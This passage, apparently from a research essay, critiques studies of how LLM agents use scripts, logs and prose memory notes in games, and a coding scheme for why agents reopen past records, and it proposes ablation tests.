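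Wu and colleagues call this kind of stale value the most damaging error. It can't have done much harm to a strong model, though, since the run with the poorer repair was the one that cleared all 183 levels, and it had the highest efficiency score of the seven. The weaker models sometimes made their code less general. One Qwen run had a function that took the step size as a parameter, but replaced it on the next level with a table of fixed steps.

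The agent never removed a mistaken claim from its prose notes. In one game, it wrote that the player was two cells wide, "corrected" this to one cell, then returned to two, and all three versions remain. Someone who reads only one entry could badly misjudge what the agent believes. The agent could resolve the contradiction by checking the log.

None of this tests a transferable skill, because the agent can't see its files from other games. The files also don't show that any particular script was necessary. Wu and colleagues argue that the agent can safely abandon scripts because it can rebuild them from the log. They could test this by deleting all the scripts at the end of a level in some runs and leaving the log in place. If they are right, the agent should need more computation in those runs but clear about as many levels as in the others.

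### Why an agent reopens a record

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) offers a way to trace how memory entries written in prose feed into decisions. It links each stored insight to the past runs behind it, which the agent can open. Each time the agent opens them, the paper's coding scheme classifies what prompted it to do so, such as a failed action, doubt about an insight or a routine check. The scheme also classifies whether the agent was looking for a way around an obstacle, the cause of a failure, a specific fact or a procedure. This second label must be supported by a quotation from the agent or a memory call, along with its place in the record.

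The last two categories roughly match the distinction between recalling a value and reusing a method. However, the scheme would undercount procedures, because it counts a case as a fact when the agent names both a fact and a procedure. An agent's stated reason may also differ from what changed its behaviour. The label, like an invocation count, therefore has to be checked against a second run without the record. If the agent opens an old refund to find the steps, but issues the next refund the same way when that record is gone, it didn't learn the steps from the record.
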